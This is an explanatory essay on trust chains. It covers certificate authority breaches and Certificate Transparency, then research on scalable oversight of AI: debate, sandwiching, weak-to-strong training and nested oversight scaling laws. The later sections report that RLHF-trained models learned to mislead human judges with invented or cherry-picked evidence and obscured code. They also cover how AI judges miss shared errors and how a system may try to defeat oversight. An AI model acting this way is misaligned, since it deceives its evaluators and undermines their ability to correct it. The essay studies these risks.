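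The DigiNotar breach became public in late August because an Iranian Gmail user saw a warning in Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other browsers had no such list and accepted DigiNotar's fake Google certificate. By late August, someone had used the certificate to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

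The auditors had missed DigiNotar's poor security, and the browser makers could not see which certificates it had issued. DigiNotar's own records were so incomplete that investigators could not determine exactly how many certificates were false. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised the company in *Operation Black Tulip* for not reporting the attack immediately. Browser makers and the Dutch government withdrew their trust in DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

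### Authorities that lost control of their delegates

In 2015 CNNIC, the organisation that runs China's .cn domain, gave an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. CNNIC said that MCS had agreed to issue certificates only for domains MCS had registered. The intermediate certificate did not enforce this limit, and MCS installed the certificate's key in a device that created certificates for other people's sites, including Google's. Google discovered them in March and removed CNNIC's roots from its products, while Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC. The browser makers had judged CNNIC fit to issue certificates, but that judgment was little evidence of how well CNNIC would choose a delegate.

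Symantec had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Google estimated that it had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. Symantec let outside partners check some applicants. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found suspicious Symantec certificates in public records, and an initial inquiry covered 127 of them. Google later estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were in question.

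Symantec replied that it had wrongly issued only 127 certificates and that they had harmed nobody. Both figures could be right if Google counted every certificate whose checks Symantec could no longer vouch for, and Symantec counted only those it knew to be wrong. Google and Mozilla decided they could not rely on Symantec's supervision of its partners. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017, and Google removed the last of Symantec's old roots from Chrome's accepted list in October 2018.

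### Removal without a known attack

Browser makers now also remove authorities that break the rules, even if no known attack resulted. In June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large North American authority. Authorities have five days to revoke improperly issued certificates, and Entrust had repeatedly missed that deadline. Cloudflare (2024), an internet infrastructure company, reported that Google complained of a "pattern of compliance failures" over six years. Mozilla set its own cutoff a few weeks after Google's.

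Many of Entrust's faults were formal. In one case, about 26,000 certificates lacked a required link to its policies. The missing link was unlikely to harm users, but the browser makers wanted to know how Entrust would behave when a faulty certificate was dangerous, and its delays in dealing with harmless ones were the best evidence they had.

In 2025 Google announced a similar cutoff for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing repeated failures to comply and to keep promises to improve. Browser makers also remove some roots for ordinary reasons. In April 2026 they dropped DigiCert's oldest roots, whose retirement the company had announced in 2023, according to Cloudflare's *DigiCert Legacy Root (G1) distrust by major browsers*.

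### The keys that auditors missed

The worst recent failure began on 30 April 2025, when staff at eMudhra, an Indian authority, generated keys for new intermediate authorities. Each private key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long. A faulty script that the staff had written to move keys between devices made eight of the keys they put into use smaller than 256, and one of these was 4. Anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates in under a second, as Markovic reported in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). With any one of them, an attacker could have forged a certificate for any website.

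Several parties had a chance to notice:

- eMudhra's staff neither tested the strength of the keys nor compared them with the originals. Either check would have revealed the problem, as the company admitted in a report described by Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*.
- Sectigo, another authority, signed certificates for all eight keys in May 2025, so that software that accepted Sectigo's roots would accept them too.
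- In the same month, eMudhra's lists of revoked certificates turned out to have invalid signatures. Staff signed the lists again with the same weak keys, according to Apar Gupta, a digital rights campaigner quoted in NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*.
- The certificates passed two audit cycles and stayed public for about 18 months, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

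The auditors may have done everything their instructions required. eMudhra pointed out that the CA/Browser Forum's rules do not require a test of key strength at that stage. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that eMudhra had followed the rules even though its keys protected nobody.

An outsider known as Wayne found the keys on 17 October 2026 while checking a public database of authorities' certificates. He used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" and sent the results to the browser makers. They could check the signatures themselves, so they did not need to know his identity or qualifications. Mozilla blocked the certificates in Firefox less than three hours after receiving the report, according to its engineer Dennis Jackson in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

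Deciding whether to keep trusting eMudhra took longer. The company first said that eight other keys from the same batch were unaffected, but revoked them on 7 November because it could not show that staff had handled them properly. Google then set a cutoff for eMudhra's remaining root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explained that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known weak keys. On 1 December, eMudhra was still waiting for a review by the accounting firm KPMG, according to Asianet Newsable's *eMudhra Hires KPMG to Assess Security Incident and Boost Controls*.

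### Limits on delegation

An authority can limit what its delegates do by writing the limits into their certificates. One such limit, the path-length constraint, sets how many more intermediate authorities may follow in the chain. If it is zero, the delegate can issue certificates to sites but cannot appoint another authority. If it is one, the delegate can appoint an authority, but that authority cannot appoint another.

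A name constraint limits which domains a delegate can vouch for. For example, a university's intermediate authority could be restricted to addresses ending in the university's own domain. Browsers that enforce the constraint will reject that authority's certificates for any other address, even if somebody steals its key.

CNNIC could have prevented most of the damage in 2015 by putting a name constraint on MCS's certificate. A path-length constraint would not have helped, because MCS issued the false certificates directly. Neither constraint would have done much about eMudhra, since a commercial authority that sells certificates to the public needs permission to vouch for almost any name. For the same reason, most roots have no name constraint. These limits therefore reduce the risk from delegates much more than from the authorities at the top.

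### Certificate Transparency

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, which lets outsiders see the certificates that authorities issue. An authority sends each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to publishing the certificate, usually within a day. The authority passes these timestamps on with the certificate. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018, and they must come from at least two log operators so that one dishonest operator cannot hide a certificate.

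The operator of a log cannot quietly remove an entry. The log's software computes a short code, called a hash, from each certificate. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single hash is left. Changing or removing any certificate would change that final hash, which the operator has signed and outsiders can save. To confirm that a certificate is in the log, someone needs only one hash from each level of pairing. For a billion certificates, that is about 30 hashes, because doubling 1 thirty times gives slightly more than a billion.

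The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to use one secretly. With such logs in 2011, Google could have found DigiNotar's false certificate for its site without waiting for a user in Iran to complain. After the eMudhra failure, Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* reports, Google found no certificates from the compromised authorities in the logs before the block. A forger could have kept a certificate out of the logs, but browsers that require timestamps would have rejected it. Much other software does not require them, so attacks on it might have left no trace, as researchers warned in an advisory quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

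Someone also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare had software monitoring the logs, but the company did not notice the certificates until outsiders reported them in September 2025, and it admitted that its monitoring had failed. Of the main browser makers, only Microsoft trusted Fina's root certificate, which limited the danger.

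### Shorter lifetimes

An authority can revoke a false certificate, but some software never checks for revocations. An expiry date works without a further message from anyone. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025) voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of site certificates in stages. The authorities would have to do more work, yet 25 of the 30 that voted were in favour, including eMudhra, according to Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*. The security researcher Scott Helme, in *shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

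| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By 2029, a false certificate that nobody notices will work for at most 47 days, about 88% less than before. Authorities will also have to check more often that a site's owner still controls the domain, which is the fact that anchors the chain. They could once reuse the result of a check for 398 days, but that limit will fall to 10.

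Short lifetimes would have done little about eMudhra's weak keys. The new limits apply to site certificates, and anyone who knew an intermediate authority's private key could have signed a new site certificate whenever the old one expired.

### Removing a root

Browser makers can end an authority's business by removing its root certificate, which gives them more power than most principals in economic models have over their supervisors. Browser makers do not depend on fees from authorities, and their own users suffer if an authority is careless. However, Google also runs its own authority, so it is judging competitors.

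Removal also harms sites that did nothing wrong, since they stop working until they get new certificates. This makes a large authority harder to punish than a small one. Google finished removing Symantec from Chrome about 19 months after its first proposal. By contrast, Mozilla removed the eMudhra root above the weak keys within three days of the report, and customers had to replace about 30,000 certificates.

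To spare existing customers, browser makers often reject only certificates issued after a certain date. A dishonest authority could get around this by backdating certificates, as the Chinese authority WoSign did in 2016 to evade an earlier deadline. For eMudhra's remaining root, Google instead used the date of a certificate's first timestamp from a public log, which eMudhra could not alter.

The threat of removal can make authorities more careful only if they care about losing the business. eMudhra's website certificates brought in about 1% of its revenue, and five days after Wayne's report, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would give them up. The threat also does nothing about mistakes that an authority doesn't know it has made.

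Some people rely on a browser maker's list without receiving its corrections. Many programs besides Firefox use Mozilla's root list but not the separate system that blocked eMudhra's certificates in Firefox. Mozilla removed the whole root from the list partly to protect people who use those programs. On Apple computers, command-line tools such as curl kept accepting the certificates after Safari blocked them, until Apple updated the system's own list.

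### The PGP web of trust

PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, came to use a system with no central authorities. Its users act as "introducers" by signing one another's keys to confirm who owns them, and each user decides whose signatures to accept.

PGP treats key validity and owner trust as separate judgments. A key is valid if it belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust, a form of referral trust, is the user's opinion of how carefully that person checks other people's keys. A user can accept someone's key as valid and still ignore the signatures that person puts on other keys.

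GnuPG, a widely used free program of the same kind, accepts a key by default if one fully trusted introducer or three partly trusted ones have signed it. The chain of signatures back to the user's own key can be at most five steps long. If each of three partly trusted introducers would sign a false key 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three sign it is 0.1%, but their agreement would add little if they all relied on the same forged passport.

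This avoids the weakest-root problem, because a careless introducer can mislead only the people who chose to trust them. But users have to rate every introducer on the path themselves, since a signature shows that a key is genuine, not that its owner checks other keys carefully. Users can't easily rate strangers, so a five-step chain is much harder to use than the default suggests.

The system remained small mainly because using it took so much effort. Users had to compare long codes, often in person, and rate their acquaintances' diligence. Even the basic functions were difficult. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, and most failed. The system was also open to abuse because anyone could sign anyone else's key. In 2019 vandals attached so many worthless signatures to two developers' public keys that GnuPG struggled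 to process them. Billions of people rely on web certificates largely because they require no effort from the user.

### How far the comparison with experts goes

Accepting the word of any approved judge is also dangerous when the judges are experts. If a government accepted a safety verdict on an AI model from any one of 100 approved evaluators, one careless evaluator could get a dangerous model approved. The risk might be higher than the 9.5% calculated for roots, because a company could search for the careless evaluator, as bond issuers shopped for ratings. A public log of every verdict, including those a company disliked, would make such shopping easier to detect.

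A log of expert verdicts would be less useful than a log of certificates. A website's owner knows which certificates they requested, so they can spot a false one in the log without consulting an expert. They also want to expose it, because it lets someone impersonate their site. An AI company may not know whether its model is dangerous, and if an evaluator wrongly approves the model, the company has little reason to complain.

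A certificate also addresses a much narrower question than people usually ask experts. It can show that a visitor has reached the site named in the address bar, but not that the site's owner is honest. A swindler who registers a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

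## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger AI

Someone judging an AI system's answer to a hard question often has nothing to compare it with, unlike a website's owner looking for false certificates. Researchers working on scalable oversight are looking for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Their experiments examine a single link of a chain, with one judge and one system that knows more than the judge.

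Experimenters can only use questions with known answers, so they have to create the gap in ability between the judge and the AI. They recruit laypeople as judges, hide a text from the judge, or use a small AI model to judge a large one.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then grade the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would check its answers. If a method kept passing such tests, people might use it on questions that no expert can check.

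In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams or about a long story they had only five minutes to read. They could chat with a model that often made mistakes. Published answer keys replaced the experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
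|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

In experiments by Bowman's team, people working with a model did better on average than either did alone. But these averages come from four people per task. The team had excluded a fifth person from each task for scoring far too high without the model (84% and 89%) to count as a non-expert. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which no one could do when supervising a superhuman system.

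Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested that participants may have used a simple strategy on the exam questions, answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. Each question had four options, so a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%. If the same person copies the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 57% of the time, the score becomes:

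0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

A person using this strategy contributes knowledge but does not judge the model's answers. The benefit shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would raise the score by only about two points.

Recchia's team also found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer exam questions correctly. This fits their explanation, although participants may have had longer conversations about harder questions.

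### Judges who know what the AI thinks

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects because participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to a model. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of those four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other participants'.

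The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73%, the group without them scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This was also true of participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

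Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. A long answer contains many true statements, and participants may have become more confident in the answer each time they confirmed one, even if its conclusion was wrong. Evaluators outside the laboratory may be in a similar position, since they often know or can guess what a model or its developer claims.

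Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to establish the size of the difference in spread, but it suggests that showing several judges the same AI answer makes their verdicts more alike, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

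### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw in an argument will recognise it once an opponent points it out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Software marked any quotation that appeared in the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which was told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

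| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored about 93%, so debate closed much of the gap. Khan's team also rated the debaters on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because greater skill helped debaters more when they defended right answers than when they defended wrong ones. But when judges heard from a single adviser, more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

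Even a judge who knew nothing about the story could rely on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text, whereas a superhuman system might also reason in ways the judge can't follow.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than unaided. But the judges did best when they read the text themselves.

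On questions with no hidden text, debate helped little or not at all. Of the two judges moderately weaker than the debaters, one improved slightly and the other showed no clear change. The weakest judge and a judge as capable as the debaters both did better without debate. Longer debates didn't help either. These tasks are closer to judging a superhuman system, since the gap between judge and debaters is in ability and not just in access to information.

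Debate looked better when Kenton's team let the AI choose which answer to defend. If it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than with a single adviser. If it chose correctly, they were somewhat more likely to reject a right answer. On the questions without a hidden text, the AI chose correctly 84% of the time. At that rate, every point of accuracy a judge loses when the AI is right takes more than five points to make up when it is wrong:

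0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a judge's rate of catching errors must rise by 99 percentage points to offset the accuracy lost to a one-point rise in its false alarm rate. Overall accuracy therefore becomes a poor way to compare oversight methods as AI systems improve, because a method that catches many more errors may still score lower. If a missed error could be disastrous, it makes more sense to report how often the judge catches errors and how often it raises false alarms.

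These experiments used existing models instructed to debate. Developers would eventually want to train models on the judge's verdicts, which could change the models' behaviour.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, this training can reward the model for making them.

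Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead human judges when no one intends it. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the models' output from before and after the training. The judges had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program.

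RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their output more often. On the passage questions, approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. With the first reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after RLHF, worse than chance. The share of programs they misjudged rose from 31% to 46%.

The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. Wen's team also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

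The programming result is less surprising than the other, because the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The short time limits also made the judges' work harder. Both models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make a judge less reliable, but the size of the effect may be quite different for large models and judges with more time.

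This is a problem for any formula that gives a link a fixed accuracy. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of right answers both before and after the model is trained, but the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 41% to 65%. Before training, their approval should raise a reader's confidence in an answer from 50% to 69%, but afterward only to 58%. The evaluators may be as skilled as before, but their approval is weaker evidence because the model has adapted to it.

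### When a judge's conviction is evidence

By Goldman's reasoning, a judge who feels certain after hearing an AI's case can treat that certainty as evidence for the case only if the AI would have been less convincing when defending a falsehood.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true and false claims. Among people who were unsure at the start, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false, so being persuaded was no evidence that the claim was true.

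Participants who were already confident in the correct answer were harder to mislead. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to ask AI systems about things they are unsure of, which is when they are easiest to mislead.

In one of the experiments, arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped the models. The advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. But the models may have argued better for positions they were already biased towards, so persuasive skill might not explain the whole difference between humans and models.

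Judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy in Khan's debates. When the researchers kept only the verdicts that human judges gave with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the questions remained and accuracy rose from 88% to 94%. These judges had heard an opponent's reply and could rely on verified quotations. A reader should therefore ask whether anyone competent argued the other side, and whether the judge could check any of the evidence, before trusting a confident judge.

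### Weak models as teachers

A strong model might also learn the right answers from a weak judge that often gets them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, using small models in place of human supervisors:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy, called the weak performance.
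2. They trained a large model on the small model's answers, including the mistakes. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the small model to the ceiling that the large model covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

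For example, if the small model scores 60%, the large model it trained scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A model that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same three steps.

A student can surpass its teacher because it already learned a great deal from its original training data, and the teacher's answers may only need to show it which task to perform. The largest model typically recovered about half the gap on 22 sets of language questions when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns's team changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers.

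Results were worse on other tasks. With the smallest teachers, students recovered almost none of the gap on chess puzzles. They usually recovered about 10% when learning to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use such predictions in RLHF, so this result is the most directly relevant to how they train models.

The size of the gap between teacher and student also matters. In an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the PGR fell steadily as the gap widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limits mathematically to the teacher's quality and the training goal, and warns against training the student for too long on weak answers. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the gap was large, students often improved at first and then got worse because they learned the teacher's mistakes.

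Reinforcing a student's confidence helps only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with its teacher. Burns's team could check this and calculate a PGR because they had the correct answers, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would lack. The student models were also trained on text by people who were good at these tasks, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out.

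### AI judges that share the model's mistakes

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so developers increasingly use other AI systems as judges. An AI judge might be very accurate on average and still miss the errors that matter, if it makes the same mistakes as the model it judges.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and one judges the other's answers by comparing them with its own. If their errors are independent, the judge will catch 90% of the other model's mistakes. If the models share half of their errors, the judge will catch only 50%.

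Counting how often the models agree does not reveal the problem clearly, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. A better measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90%, which is 44% of the way from 82% to complete agreement:

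(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) treats similarity among capable models as a threat to AI judging. If errors become more alike as models improve, switching to a more accurate AI judge could help less than its score suggests. Judges may also favour models from their own family. In Kenton's experiments, Google's Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspected this kind of preference.

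Developers can correct an AI judge's bias by having experts check a sample of its verdicts. Florian Dorner and colleagues found that this saves little expert labelling when the judge is no better than the model it judges. In the standard statistical method, the fraction of expert labels saved is at most the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

Take a model that gives right answers 90% of the time and a judge that is wrong about 10% of those answers. The saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

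- If half its mistakes are missed errors and half are false alarms, the correlation is 0.44 and the saving is about 20%.
- If it catches every error and all its mistakes are false alarms, the correlation is 0.67 and the saving is about 44%.

The second case is the best possible for a judge with this error rate. As the model and judge improve together, the largest possible reduction in expert labels approaches half but never reaches it. A developer that would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels to measure a model's accuracy would still need more than 500, from experts who can tell whether the model's answers are right.

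## How many steps of nested oversight help

When no expert can tell whether a model's answers are right, developers might still be able to improve the judges' ability in steps. In this approach, called nested oversight, people supervise a model slightly more able than themselves, that model helps them supervise a better one, and so on. Each step crosses a smaller capability gap than supervising the final model directly would, but each added step is another point where oversight can fail.

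### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's own help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed repeating three steps:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones. To compare two designs for a transit system, they might ask about each design's cost, usefulness and risks.
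2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines the answers.
3. The developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.

At first the model can't help the person, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns too. The collaboration can be inefficient, because the model has something to learn from if a person with ten copies of it does even a little better than one copy alone.

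Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned all five almost as quickly as models trained on the right answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and it already contained a good way to divide each problem. It could also look up basic facts, such as whether two points were connected, which gave the chain a reliable starting point. It remained unclear whether people can divide real problems this way.

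Accuracy fell slightly with each level of difficulty. In one problem, the model had to track an item through up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. The program split 32 shuffles into two sets of 16, and the model had to get both right. If it is right about 16 shuffles 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the combined answer for 32 will be right only 98% of the time.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the model's copies also inspect the model whenever it changes. This might catch a fault before the next round of training builds on it.

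### Recursive reward modelling

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases recursive reward modelling on this idea. An AI agent first learns to earn high ratings from a person, as in RLHF. That agent then helps the person rate a second agent, the second helps with a third, and so on.

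Rating a novel written by an AI takes a long time because someone has to read it. AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people could train the assistants first. But if nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, the AI that writes it might do anything with that aspect.

The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues admit that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. The earlier experiments on persuasive wrong answers are a reason to be cautious about relying on explanations.

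Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next or whether training could dampen them. If the errors stayed within limits, they thought, one could argue by induction that the whole series is safe, by showing that the first agent is safe and that each agent's safety guarantees the next one's. A step that only usually works would not support such a proof.

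### Tests with intermediate models

Burns and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea, called bootstrapping, in their experiments with weak teachers and strong students. They put two intermediate-sized models between the smallest and the largest, and each model taught the next. On chess puzzles, the largest models did substantially better than when they learned directly from the smallest. The gains were small on language questions, and there were none on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Chess was the task where students had recovered less of the performance gap as it widened, so smaller steps could help more there.

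Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, returned to chess with newer models and added a filter. A small network reads a teacher's internal activity and estimates whether each answer is right, and the student learns only from the answers with the highest scores. The first teacher had 0.6 billion parameters, and the table gives the share of puzzles that larger students solved:

| Student's size (parameters) | Taught directly, no filter | End of a chain, no filter | Taught directly, with filter | End of a chain, with filter |
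|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.0% | 30.1% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 40.1% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 39.1% | 44.1% | 48.2% |

With the filter, the chain added four points for the largest student, compared with only one point without it. The chain's benefit with the filter also grew with each increase in student size. The largest student beat a model that solved 40.0% after training on the same number of official solutions, mainly because the filter selected more useful puzzles.

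However, the filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions, and filters worked less well when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied them to a different kind of task. A developer would therefore need some correct answers for the relevant kind of task to start the chain.

Collecting more of a weak teacher's answers may not make up for the teacher's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, a student trained on those answers does not converge on the truth, because the errors are systematic. Adding the student's earlier training data generally doesn't solve this, since that data is biased too.

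### Calculating the best number of steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each step as a game between a judge and a more able system that is trying to defeat oversight. Both have Elo ratings for the game. If the judge's rating is G and the other system's is H, the judge's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. A judge who is 400 points behind wins 9.1% of the time.

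Engels and colleagues distinguish a system's rating at one game from its general ability. They assume that as general ability increases, skill at a task stays flat until the system is able enough to attempt it, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once there is nothing left to learn. They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by making the total 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a model that has found this strategy gains nothing from being more capable. The language models' results roughly followed the three phases, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

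In nested oversight, the winning judge's side gets a trustworthy new system, which becomes the judge in the next game. One lost game spoils everything after it, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The formula is simplest if an extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first judge and the final system, A the judge's advantage over an opponent of equal ability, and n the number of equal steps. Then:

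P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))]^n

The best number of steps, which Engels and colleagues write as n*, is the one that makes P(n) largest.

### Two cases at a gap of 400 points

Suppose the final system is 400 points more able than the first judge. In one case, a judge and an opponent of equal ability are evenly matched, so A is 0. In the other, the task favours the judge by 400 points.

| Number of steps | Evenly matched at equal ability | Task favours the judge by 400 points |
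|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 36.7% |

In the evenly matched case, splitting the gap in two raises the chance of winning each game from 9% to 24%. But the judges now have to win twice, so their overall chance falls from 9% to less than 6% (24% of 24%). Even with tiny steps, each game would be close to a coin toss, so adding more steps would only lower the chance of winning every game.

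When the task favours the judge, two steps raise the judge's chance of winning each game from 50% to 76%, which is enough to make up for playing twice. Beyond two steps, the added risk from extra games outweighs the benefit of narrower gaps. A judge with this advantage still loses about one game in eleven, however small the steps are.

Extra steps help only when judging is easier than deceiving for two systems of equal ability, and a slight advantage for the judge may not be enough. At a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the judge would win at least 73% of games against an equally able opponent.

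A wider ability gap can justify more steps. Engels and colleagues showed that as the judge's advantage grows very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10) / 400, where D is the gap in points. This is about one step for every 174 points, or roughly nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points and two for a gap of 400. They also proved that one step is best when two sides of equal ability would be evenly matched, and when the game is very hard for the judge.

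Judges and the systems they judge may also gain skill at different rates as their ability increases. If judges gain more from each point of ability, their advantage grows with each step, which favours more steps. If the systems gain more, oversight that works in the early steps can fail in later ones.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another, fitted lines to the ratings and calculated the chance of success at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

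| Game | The judge's task | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an opponent | Both sides improved, judges faster | 13.5% |
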